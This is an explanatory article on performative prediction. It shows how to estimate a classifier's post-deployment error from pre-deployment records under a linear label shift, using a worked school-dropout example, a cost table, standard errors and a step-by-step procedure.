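# Estimating performative risk before deployment: unbiased estimates from pre-deployment data

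## What performative risk is and why ordinary test error misses it

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning concerned with predictors whose outputs change the outcomes they predict. In a standard example, a model flags a pupil as likely to drop out, the school responds with tutoring and a counsellor, and the pupil, who would otherwise have left, graduates. When an analyst later compares the flags with the outcomes, this flag counts as an error. In records from before the school had such a model, a similar pupil would have dropped out and the same flag would have counted as correct. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, used graduation warnings in American schools to illustrate how successful help makes correct predictions look inaccurate.

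The performative risk of a predictor is its expected loss on the data that arise once it is in use. A loss is a score for how bad a single prediction was. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. A school would like to know that rate before it commits to a model, but at that point it has only records from before the model was used. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) showed in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* that for certain kinds of change, these records are enough to estimate it, provided that someone can state how outcomes respond to predictions.

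The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be reliable, because people would act on them and so make them wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast can still exist if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), recounts this history. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in an earlier paper, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2020).

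### Two risks and the shift between them

Perdomo and colleagues added one object to the usual theory, a function $D$ that assigns a data distribution to every predictor. $D(h)$ is the distribution of features $X$ (what the school has on file about a pupil) and outcomes $Y$ that results from acting on the predictor $h$. The literature calls $D$ the distribution map; "shift model" is a plainer name for any stated rule of this kind. With it, the performative risk is

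$$PR(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(h)}\,[\,\ell(h;X,Y)\,],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Ordinary test error, the error rate on records held back from training, is the same average over a different distribution, the one from before deployment. If $D_0$ is that older distribution, the test error estimates $\mathrm{Risk}(h, D_0)$. So $h$ enters the test error once, through its predictions, and enters the performative risk a second time through the data.

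Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with an identity:

$$PR(h) = \mathrm{Risk}(h, D_0) + \big[\,\mathrm{Risk}(h, D(h)) - \mathrm{Risk}(h, D_0)\,\big].$$

With enough old records, we can estimate the first term as precisely as we like, but those records don't help us estimate the bracketed term. A larger test set therefore gives a more precise estimate of the first term, not of performative risk.

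A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that test error can be higher or lower than the loss after deployment. A feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the predictor puts the chance of heads at $1/2 + \theta x$. The actual chance is $1/2 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the coin responds to the prediction. Under squared loss, the expected loss on old records, where the $\varepsilon$ term is absent, is $1/4 - 2\mu\theta + \theta^2$. After deployment it is $1/4 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, a difference of $-2\varepsilon\theta^2$. If $\mu = \theta = 0.2$, the old records give a loss of 0.210, but the loss after deployment is 0.194 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.226 when $\varepsilon = -0.2$.

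This form of the shift model is a simplification. It assumes that the same predictor always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. It also describes the distribution only after people have finished reacting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may take hours for road traffic and years for loans.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

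A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating (often called "self-negating") if it makes that outcome less likely. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service's prediction that a road will be clear is self-defeating if drivers respond by filling the road.

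Acting on a forecast can make it look more accurate or less accurate, depending on what people do. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. A transplant patient with severe lung failure and a predicted survival of 9 percent goes without the machine and dies, so the model looks right. In their other example, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the model seems to have overstated the danger.

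A low performative risk is therefore no evidence that a model does good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the wrong patients. Survival in the untreated group gets worse, the survival gap between the groups widens, and the model still separates them well after deployment. In the dropout example, the reverse problem can arise, because a school that chose its model only by lowest performative risk could penalise the flags that lead to effective help.

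For this reason, some medical researchers want to estimate a different quantity. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians who treat flagged patients and prevent some of the predicted events. Measured accuracy fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's ability to predict had not changed. They regard the fall as an artefact and estimate how accurate the model would have been if it had not been deployed. This is a reasonable goal, but the estimate is closer to ordinary test error than to performative risk, which is based on the outcomes that occur after deployment, including any the model has changed.

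### Shifts in labels and shifts in features

Kim and Perdomo use the term outcome performativity for cases where a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. Dropout prediction fits well, since flagging a pupil cannot change last year's grades. Formally, a person with features $x$ who receives prediction $\hat y$ has outcome 1 with probability $p^*(x,\hat y)$. For a classifier with two possible outputs, the shift model therefore consists of two probabilities for each kind of pupil, one with a flag and one without. Kirev and colleagues mostly study a narrower family, the linear label shift, in which the new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor, plus a constant. The prediction determines both the factor and the constant.

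The notation $p^*(x,\hat y)$ relies on the strong assumption that predictions for other pupils don't affect a pupil's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school's resources are finite, so help for one pupil may mean less for another.

Features shift when people try to influence the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict student success. Strategic classification, the standard account of such behaviour, assumes that people change their features as far as the better prediction is worth the effort or expense, while their true labels stay the same. Features and labels can also change together. Kirev and colleagues give the example of job candidates who prepare for a firm's known interview questions, which improves some of the skills being assessed but also makes a good interview a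 weaker sign of ability.

Under a pure label shift, the pre-deployment records still contain the right mix of people, so estimating performative risk only requires adjusting their outcomes. When features change, the mix is wrong too, and the records may not include some kinds of people who appear after deployment.

### What "unbiased" promises

Suppose a school could repeatedly draw a fresh set of 1,000 pupil records from the same population and compute an estimate of $PR(h)$ from each set. The variance of these estimates measures how widely they scatter around their average. Their bias is that average minus the true value, and an estimate is unbiased if its bias is zero. More records reduce the variance but do not remove a bias like test error's, which equals the bracket in the identity above with its sign reversed.

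An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample, and a slightly biased estimate that varies much less may well be closer most of the time. Unbiasedness also depends on the shift model being right. If the school assumes that help prevents half of all dropouts among flagged pupils but it really prevents a tenth, the estimates will average out to the wrong number.

Unbiasedness also requires that the analyst fixed the predictor before looking at the records used for the estimate. Suppose ten candidate predictors all have a true performative risk of 30 percent, and their estimates carry independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the ten will average about 27.7 percent, because choosing the lowest estimate favors predictors whose risk happened to be underestimated. Kirev and colleagues therefore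 prove unbiasedness for a given $h$ and then derive a separate bound that holds for every predictor in a class at once, which is what a choice among candidates requires.

### Learning the shift by deploying models

Most earlier work assumed that the shift was unknown and had to be learned by deploying models. Perdomo and colleagues analysed repeated retraining, in which each new predictor is fitted to the data collected after deploying the previous one. When the loss is well behaved and the population responds weakly and smoothly, the process settles on a predictor that is the best one for the data it produces, which they call performatively stable. A performatively stable predictor need not have the lowest performative risk. In the coin example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, while the lowest performative risk is at $\theta = 1/3$.

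Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts can match outcomes on average in every group one checks and still have the highest performative risk available. For example, suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50 percent is then perfectly calibrated but has a squared loss of 1/4, while a forecast of 0 or 100 percent would never be wrong.

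Methods that aim directly at low performative risk usually have to explore. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, evaluate the known loss on current data and use extra deployments only to measure the population's response. But each step of their algorithm still deploys one slightly altered model per adjustable parameter, plus a trial model. A dropout model with 40 weights would need 41 deployments per step, and the outcome takes years to observe. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that even a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. They also note that the usual smoothness assumptions fail wherever people act on a cutoff, as schools and doctors often do, because a tiny change in a score can then determine whether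 someone gets help.

Besides costing money, a trial deployment of a poor model has real consequences for the pupils it affects. Kehrenberg and colleagues list expense and possible ethical problems among the reasons against recording a distribution map through a series of real deployments, and they knew of no work that had done so.

### Three data situations

What an analyst can do without deploying the candidate depends on what kind of predictions, if any, the people in the existing records received.

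If no pupil was flagged, the records give the baseline probability $p(x)$, the chance that a pupil with features $x$ drops out when there is no model. They don't show how pupils respond to a flag. Two districts could have old records that follow the same distribution, even though help will work in one and do nothing in the other. Any formula that uses only those records would give the same answer on average in both districts, but their performative risks would differ. The size of the effect therefore has to come from another source. Kirev and colleagues address this situation by taking the shift as known.

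Kim and Perdomo work with data in which predictions were assigned at random. Flagged and unflagged pupils with the same features then differ systematically only in the flag, so comparing their outcomes estimates its effect. One such experiment can be used to evaluate many candidate predictors, as long as the flags shift only outcomes and each pupil responds only to their own flag. The drawback is that some pupils who need help will go unflagged so that the data can be collected.

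In the remaining case, which is probably common in practice, an earlier model was already in use. Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023 but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), did not systematically collect data on the help that schools gave in response to its warnings. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) estimated that placing a pupil in the high-risk group raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12 percent. Because that interval includes zero, nearly a decade of statewide data did not establish whether the warnings had helped.

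In records of this kind, the dropout rate among previously flagged pupils already includes the effect of any help they got. An analyst can easily mistake it for the baseline rate without predictions, and will then count the effect of help twice if they apply an assumed effect to it.

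## Computing the estimate when predictions shift labels linearly

Suppose a school has pupil records from years when it used no dropout model, and it knows how a flag will change a pupil's chance of dropping out. If that change is linear, the school can estimate a candidate model's performative risk by sorting the old records into four groups and taking a weighted average. Kirev and colleagues proved in a few lines that this average is unbiased.

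### The linear label shift

Under a linear label shift, deploying the predictor $h$ changes a person's baseline probability $p(x)$ of having $Y = 1$ to

$$\tilde p_h(x) = \begin{cases} a_1\,p(x) + a_2 & \text{if } h(x) = 1,\\ a_3\,p(x) + a_4 & \text{if } h(x) = -1. \end{cases}$$

The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the effect of receiving the prediction 1, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ describe the effect of receiving −1. If predictions have no effect, $a_1 = a_3 = 1$ and $a_2 = a_4 = 0$.

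The result has to be a probability, which limits the constants. Someone with $p(x) = 0$ who receives the prediction 1 ends up with probability $a_2$, and someone with $p(x) = 1$ ends up with $a_1 + a_2$. Because the rule is linear, if both of these lie between 0 and 1, so do all the values between them. The same condition applies to $a_4$ and $a_3 + a_4$. These limits allow a negative multiplier. In one of their simulations, Kirev and colleagues let $a_1$ fall as low as −3/4 while $a_2$ rose to 1, so that among people predicted positive, those with the highest baseline probability ended up with the lowest probability.

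It is often easier to think in terms of two rates. Let $r$ be the share of people headed for $Y = 1$ whom the prediction diverts to −1, and let $f$ be the share of people headed for −1 whom it pushes to 1. The new probability is then

$$(1-r)\,p(x) + f\,(1-p(x)) = (1-r-f)\,p(x) + f,$$

so $a_1 = 1 - r - f$ and $a_2 = f$. For a dropout flag, $r$ is the share of dropouts that help prevents, and $f$ is the share of other pupils whom the flag drives out of school, perhaps by discouraging them. The limits on the constants just require both rates to be between 0 and 1.

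Kirev and colleagues use a placebo effect as an example, with constants $(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4) = (1-a,\ a,\ 1,\ 0)$. Here $Y = 1$ means a patient recovers and $h = 1$ is a forecast of recovery. An optimistic forecast causes a share $a$ of the patients who would otherwise have stayed ill to recover, and a pessimistic forecast has no effect. If $a = 0.2$, an optimistic forecast raises a 30 percent chance of recovery to 44 percent. It raises a 90 percent chance to only 92 percent, because few of those patients would have stayed ill.

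A dropout flag that leads to useful help has the opposite effect. Here $r$ is positive and $f$ is zero, so every flagged pupil's chance of dropping out falls by the same proportion.

The constants depend on what people do with a prediction as well as on the prediction itself. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, for example, Wisconsin issued no prescriptive guidelines on how educators should act on its dropout risk scores. Two Wisconsin schools with identical scores could therefore have had quite different constants. A school that wants to use the linear shift has to decide how it will respond to a flag before it can quantify the effect.

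Setting $a_3 = 1$ and $a_4 = 0$ for unflagged pupils also assumes that they fare as they would in a school without a model. But a teacher who sees a "low risk" label might stop checking on a pupil who was quietly struggling, in which case $a_4$ would be above zero.

### From performative risk to an average over old records

For a yes-or-no classifier with the usual zero-one loss, the performative risk is the probability that the prediction and the post-deployment label disagree. Kirev and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 expresses this probability in terms of the pre-deployment data.

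The derivation starts by splitting the risk according to the prediction. A prediction of 1 is wrong if the new label is −1, which has probability $1 - \tilde p_h(x)$. A prediction of −1 is wrong with probability $\tilde p_h(x)$. If $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, then

$$PR(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=1\}\,(1-\tilde p_h(X)) + \mathbf{1}\{h(X)=-1\}\,\tilde p_h(X)\big].$$

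This expectation averages over the features of people in the pre-deployment data. That is valid only if deployment leaves the distribution of features unchanged, as it does in the outcome-performative setting that Perdomo studies.

Substituting the shift for $\tilde p_h$ gives

$$PR(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=1\}\,(1 - a_1 p(X) - a_2) + \mathbf{1}\{h(X)=-1\}\,(a_3 p(X) + a_4)\big].$$

Everything in this expression now refers to the time before deployment, but $p(X)$ is still unknown. A record contains only a pupil's actual outcome, and no pupil's file lists a probability of dropping out. Fortunately, $p(x)$ is by definition the average of $\mathbf{1}\{Y=1\}$ among people with features $x$. Since those people all receive the same prediction, we can swap one for the other inside the expectation:

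$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=1\}\,p(X)\big] = \mathbb{P}[Y=1,\ h(X)=1],$$

and similarly for $h(X) = -1$. Making both swaps gives the lemma:

$$\begin{aligned} PR(h) ={}& \mathbb{P}[h(X)=1]\,(1-a_2) - \mathbb{P}[h(X)=1,\,Y=1]\,a_1 \\ &+ \mathbb{P}[h(X)=-1]\,a_4 + \mathbb{P}[h(X)=-1,\,Y=1]\,a_3. \end{aligned}$$

The swap works because $p(X)$ is only ever multiplied by a constant. Suppose flagged pupils have a 60 percent baseline chance of dropping out and help halves it to 30 percent, so 70 percent of the flags will be wrong. In the old records, 60 percent of these pupils dropped out and 40 percent did not. The formula assigns $1 - a_1 = 0.5$ to each dropout and 1 to each non-dropout, for an average of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$. The average is correct even though neither 0.5 nor 1 is the right error probability for any of these pupils.

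Replacing the probabilities in the lemma with the corresponding shares in a sample of $n$ records gives the performative empirical risk, or PER:

$$\begin{aligned} PR_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ &\mathbf{1}\{h(X_i)=1\}\,\big(1 - a_2 - a_1\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\}\big) \\ &+ \mathbf{1}\{h(X_i)=-1\}\,\big(a_4 + a_3\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\}\big) \Big]. \end{aligned}$$

Each term of the sum has expected value $PR(h)$, so the average does too, which makes the PER unbiased. For this, it is enough that each record comes from the population in which the school will use the model and that the analyst fixed $h$ beforehand. Kirev and colleagues also assume that the records are independent, which matters for the standard error but isn't needed for unbiasedness.

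The PER does not require a model of $p(x)$. An analyst could instead fit one and plug its output into the second line of the derivation, but any systematic error in the fitted probabilities would carry over into the estimate.

Because labels and predictions are both coded as 1 or −1, it is also possible to write the indicators as ordinary arithmetic. For instance, $\mathbf{1}\{h=1\}$ is $(1+h)/2$, and $\mathbf{1}\{Y=1, h=1\}$ is $(1+Y)(1+h)/4$. Collecting terms gives a form with four coefficients, which Kirev and colleagues use in most of their paper. If a bar marks an average over the records, it is

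$$PR_n(h) = \alpha_4 + \alpha_1\,\overline{h} + \alpha_2\,\overline{Y} + \alpha_3\,\overline{Yh},$$

with

$$\begin{aligned} \alpha_1 &= \tfrac{1}{4}(2 - a_1 - 2a_2 - a_3 - 2a_4), & \alpha_2 &= \tfrac{1}{4}(a_3 - a_1),\\ \alpha_3 &= -\tfrac{1}{4}(a_1 + a_3), & \alpha_4 &= \tfrac{1}{4}(2 - a_1 - 2a_2 + a_3 + 2a_4). \end{aligned}$$

If predictions have no effect, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are zero and each record contributes $(1 - Yh)/2$, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The PER is then the ordinary test error. If predictions do shift labels, a record's contribution also depends on which prediction the person received, since correct flags and correct non-flags may stay correct at very different rates after deployment.

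### The cost table

The four-coefficient form is convenient for algebra but hard to read. Since a record can have only four combinations of prediction and original label, the PER is just an average of four numbers:

| Prediction | Cost if the original label is $Y = 1$ | Cost if the original label is $Y = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h = 1$ | $1 - a_1 - a_2$ | $1 - a_2$ |
| $h = -1$ | $a_3 + a_4$ | $a_4$ |

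Each of these costs is the sum of the terms whose indicators equal 1 for that combination. For a flagged pupil who dropped out, both $(1 - a_2)$ and $-a_1$ apply, so the cost is $1 - a_1 - a_2$. For a flagged pupil who did not drop out, only $(1 - a_2)$ applies.

Each cost is the probability that the prediction is wrong after a random flip of the original label. If a flagged pupil dropped out in the old data, the label flips to −1 with probability $r = 1 - a_1 - a_2$. If the pupil stayed, it flips to 1 with probability $f = a_2$. Among flagged pupils with baseline probability $p(x)$, the share with label 1 after the flips is $(1-r)\,p(x) + f\,(1-p(x))$, which equals the shifted probability $a_1 p(x) + a_2$. A flag on an original dropout is wrong if the label flips, so its cost is $r$. A flag on a pupil who stayed is wrong unless the label flips, so its cost is $1 - f$. The same argument with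 $a_3$ and $a_4$ gives the costs for unflagged pupils. Computing the PER is therefore the same as averaging the loss over these flips.

The flips don't have to match what happens to individual pupils. A flag might keep some pupils from dropping out and cause others to drop out who would have stayed. Different mixtures of these effects could produce the same new probabilities, and the performative risk would then be the same, because it depends only on how often each prediction is wrong.

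Researchers who study mislabelled training data use the same mathematics. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) study labels whose probability of flipping depends on a person's features and true label. They show that the new probability of label 1 is a linear function of the old one, and the two flip rates determine its multiplier and constant. In the linear label shift, the flip rates depend on the features only through the prediction.

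But work on label noise usually goes in the opposite direction, from corrupted labels back to clean ones, which is harder. Menon and colleagues must assume that the two flip rates sum to less than 1, since otherwise the corrupted labels could carry no information about the clean ones. In the notation used here, that means $a_1 > 0$. The PER does not require this condition because it starts from the original labels, so there are no flips to undo.

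*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) recovers the loss on clean labels by inverting the matrix of flip probabilities. The corrected loss is also unbiased, but it can be negative. Suppose help halves dropout among flagged pupils, and an analyst has only the labels recorded after the help. To recover the original error rate of the flags, the inverted matrix assigns a loss of −1 to each flagged dropout and 1 to each flagged pupil who stayed. For the same shift, the PER uses the original labels and assigns a loss of 0.5 to each flagged dropout and 1 to each flagged pupil who stayed. As long as the constants are within their limits, every loss in the PER is a probability, so the estimate is always between 0 and 1.

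The table also gives a direct estimate of the gap between ordinary test error and performative risk. Let $q_{11}$ be the share of records with $h = 1$ and $Y = 1$, let $q_{10}$ be the share with $h = 1$ and $Y = -1$, and define $q_{01}$ and $q_{00}$ in the same way for $h = -1$. If $r'$ and $f'$ are the flip rates for people who receive the prediction −1, then

$$PR_n(h) - \text{test error} = r\,q_{11} - f\,q_{10} - r'\,q_{01} + f'\,q_{00}.$$

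A shift in labels raises the error when predictions that were correct on the old data become wrong, and lowers it when wrong predictions become correct. A flag that prevents many dropouts therefore adds the most error when the model was good at identifying future dropouts.

Other losses need only a small change. If a missed dropout counts five times as much as an unnecessary flag, the expected loss after the flip replaces each probability of being wrong. An unflagged pupil whose original label was dropout then has an expected loss of 5 instead of 1 if $a_3 = 1$ and $a_4 = 0$, and the losses for flagged pupils stay the same.

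### The pupil example

A school has 1,000 pupil records from before it had a model. The candidate model would have flagged 400 of these pupils, of whom 300 dropped out. It would have left the other 600 unflagged, of whom 150 dropped out. The model is wrong about the 100 flagged pupils who stayed and the 150 unflagged pupils who dropped out, so its ordinary test error is 250/1,000 = 0.25.

The table below gives the costs for two possible effects of a flag. In the first, help halves the chance that a flagged pupil drops out, so the constants are (0.5, 0, 1, 0). In the second, the flag is self-fulfilling and causes half of the flagged pupils who would have stayed to drop out, so the constants are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unflagged pupils are unaffected in both cases.

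| Group in the old records | Pupils | Cost with no effect | Cost if help halves dropout | Cost if the flag is self-fulfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, dropped out | 300 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flagged, stayed | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unflagged, dropped out | 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unflagged, stayed | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average cost** | | **0.25** | **0.40** | **0.20** |

If help halves dropout, the PER is

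$$\frac{300 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 1 + 150 \times 1 + 450 \times 0}{1000} = 0.40.$$

The four-coefficient form gives the same answer. Here $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.125$, $\alpha_3 = -0.375$ and $\alpha_4 = 0.625$. The averages of $h$, $Y$ and $Yh$ over the records are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, so the PER is $-0.025 - 0.0125 - 0.1875 + 0.625 = 0.40$.

The increase of 0.15 over the test error comes entirely from the 300 flagged pupils who dropped out in the old data. With help, about 150 pupils like them would stay in school, and each would count as a false alarm. The share of flags that are wrong would rise from 25 to 62.5 percent, while the expected number of dropouts per 1,000 pupils would fall from 450 to 300.

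If the flag is self-fulfilling, the error falls to 0.20 because about 50 of the 100 students flagged as false alarms now drop out, and the number of dropouts rises to 500. The error is lowest in the case where the model does harm, so a school that wants fewer dropouts should also look at the expected number of dropouts, which it can calculate from the same four counts and constants.

The effect on unflagged pupils can matter as much. Suppose help halves dropout among flagged pupils, but teachers give the others less attention, and one in ten of the unflagged pupils who would have stayed now drops out. The constants become (0.5, 0, 0.9, 0.1), and the 450 pupils in the last group have a loss of 0.1 each, which raises the PER from 0.40 to 0.445.

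### The standard error for a fixed predictor

The PER is an average of $n$ costs, so its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) follows from the usual formula for an average. If $c_i$ is the cost of record $i$ and $\bar c$ is the average cost, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (c_i - \bar c)^2}.$$

When help halves dropout, the average squared cost is $(300 \times 0.25 + 100 + 150)/1000 = 0.325$. Subtracting $0.40^2$ leaves a variance of 0.165, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.165/1000}$, or about 0.013. The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.40, runs from about 0.375 to 0.425. In the self-fulfilling case, the variance is 0.135, the standard error is about 0.012, and the interval runs from about 0.177 to 0.223.

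The usual formula for the standard error of an error rate, $\sqrt{\bar c(1-\bar c)/n}$, is right only if every score is 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, points out that this formula tends to give error bars that are too wide for fractional scores. For the case where help halves dropout, it gives 0.0155 instead of 0.0128. An analyst would get the larger standard error by flipping the labels at random, once per record, and computing an error rate on the result. That estimate would also be unbiased, but the random flips would add noise that the cost table averages away.

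Because the losses lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most about 1/4. A standard error of 0.01 therefore never needs more than about 2,500 independent records, and about 1,650 would be enough in the example with effective help.

Records from the same school are often not independent. If one school had an excellent counsellor throughout the period, for example, its pupils' outcomes will resemble each other more than those of pupils elsewhere. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for data of this sort. In the notation used here, it is

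$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\ \sum_{i \ne j \text{ in school } s} (c_i - \bar c)(c_j - \bar c)}.$$

The added term is positive when pupils in the same school tend to have costs on the same side of the average. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. In the pupil example, if the 1,000 records come from 20 schools with 50 pupils each, and the costs of two pupils from the same school have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error rises from 0.013 to about 0.024.

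The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors also requires enough records for the average to be roughly normally distributed. In simulations with 0-or-1 scores, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that nominal 95 percent intervals from 100 data points contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They also found that clustered standard errors do not fix the problem when data are scarce. They consider the method adequate for tests with thousands of examples. A sample of 1,000 pupils is probably large enough, but 50 pupils per school would be too few for a reliable interval for each school.

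For 0-or-1 scores in small samples, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a correction designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval does not apply to fractional losses, but the Bayesian one does with a small extension. The losses are known, so only the population shares of the four groups are uncertain. An analyst can draw many plausible sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for proportions that sum to 1, using each group's count plus one as its parameter. The analyst then computes the average loss for each set and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these averages.

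A more cautious option is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent, bounded quantities without assuming a normal distribution. Kirev and colleagues apply it to finite sets of candidate predictors. For one fixed predictor, with costs between 0 and 1, it guarantees with at least 95 percent probability that

$$|PR_n(h) - PR(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.043 for 1,000 records and 0.136 for 100. Kirev and colleagues' version has an extra factor of $2(|\alpha_1| + |\alpha_2| + |\alpha_3|)$, which is 1.25 in both pupil examples. The cost table shows that a factor of 1 is enough whenever the constants stay within their limits.

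None of these intervals accounts for error in the constants. In the example with effective help, changing $a_1$ by 0.1 changes the PER by 0.03, more than two standard errors, so uncertainty about the effect of a flag can easily exceed sampling error.

### Why the records must be held out

A model usually fits the records it was trained on better than it fits new ones. Suppose the same school had counted its four groups in the training data and found 340 correct flags, 60 wrong flags, 110 missed dropouts and 490 correct non-flags. With help that halves dropout, the PER would be 0.34, although the model's performative risk is closer to 0.40. Knowing the constants exactly would not correct this underestimate, because the error is in the counts.

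Held-out records can also become less reliable for estimating error if an analyst reuses them many times. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an extreme case. An analyst generates many random predictors, keeps those that score better than chance on the held-out data, and combines them by majority vote. The combined predictor is still no better than chance on new data, but on the held-out data it appears to beat chance by a margin that grows with the square root of the ratio of predictors to records. The PER has the same weakness, since it equals ordinary test error when predictions have no effect. Adjusting a dropout model's cutoff several times to lower its PER on the same records is a milder version of this mistake.

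### The procedure

1. Decide what each prediction will lead to in practice, such as a meeting with a counsellor for every flagged pupil. Write down the four constants that describe the effect, usually from a randomised trial, and check that $a_2$, $a_1 + a_2$, $a_4$ and $a_3 + a_4$ all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Set aside a random sample of pre-deployment records in which nobody received a prediction. Do not use them to train the model, select its features or set its cutoff.
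3. Finish the candidate predictor $h$, including its cutoff, and then run it on the held-out records.
4. Count the records in each of the four combinations of prediction and original label.
5. Compute the four costs from the constants. For $h = 1$ they are $1 - a_1 - a_2$ when $Y = 1$ and $1 - a_2$ when $Y = -1$. For $h = -1$ they are $a_3 + a_4$ and $a_4$.
6. Multiply each count by its cost, add up the results and divide by the number of records to get the PER. To catch coding mistakes, repeat the calculation with the constants (1, 0, 1, 0), which should return the ordinary test error.
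7. Compute the standard error from the individual costs, with the clustered formula if the records come in groups such as schools.
8. Report the PER together with its standard error, the ordinary test error and the constants, and give a range of estimates if the constants are uncertain.

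## Which label shifts allow an unbiased estimate

The PER can use a recorded outcome in place of $p(x)$ because a linear shift only multiplies $p(x)$ by one constant and adds another. This substitution would not work if the shift squared $p(x)$. Let $B$ be 1 if a pupil dropped out and 0 otherwise. Then $B^2$ equals $B$, so it averages to $p(x)$, not $p(x)^2$. For pupils with a 50 percent chance of dropping out, the average is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

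No other function of the label does better. If an analyst assigns the number $t_1$ to a dropout and $t_0$ to anyone else, the average at $x$ is $t_0 + (t_1 - t_0)\,p(x)$, which is linear in $p(x)$ for any $t_0$ and $t_1$. Kirev and colleagues similarly note that because labels and predictions are coded as 1 or −1, any higher power of them reduces to a term already in the PER. So if each feature value appears only once in the records, an unbiased estimate requires a linear shift, meaning that for every $x$ and every prediction, the new probability must be a known multiple of $p(x)$ plus a known constant.

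### Varying effects, other losses and more classes

The multiplier and the constant can differ between pupils, as long as the analyst can compute them from the features. Suppose help prevents half of the dropouts among flagged pupils in grade 9 but only a quarter in grade 12. If 200 of the 300 flagged dropouts in the pupil example were in grade 9 and 100 in grade 12, their costs are 0.5 and 0.25, and the PER is

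$$\frac{200 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 0.25 + 100 + 150}{1000} = 0.375.$$

But the effect can't depend on $p(x)$ itself, which nobody knows. A school might think that help works best for the pupils at highest risk. If the effect depends on a risk score in the pupil's file, the analyst can look up the score and the PER is still unbiased, but if it depends on $p(x)$, the pupil's true probability of dropping out, the shift is nonlinear in $p(x)$ and the PER is no longer unbiased.

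The loss can have any shape, because the expected loss over a yes-or-no outcome is always linear in the probability of that outcome. Take a model that outputs a dropout risk $s$ between 0 and 1, scored by squared loss. If a score of $s$ leads to the flip rates $r(s)$ and $f(s)$, the costs are

$$(1-r(s))(1-s)^2 + r(s)\,s^2 \quad\text{and}\quad f(s)(1-s)^2 + (1-f(s))\,s^2$$

for a pupil who dropped out and one who stayed. With a score of 0.7 and help that prevents half of all dropouts, these are 0.29 and 0.49.

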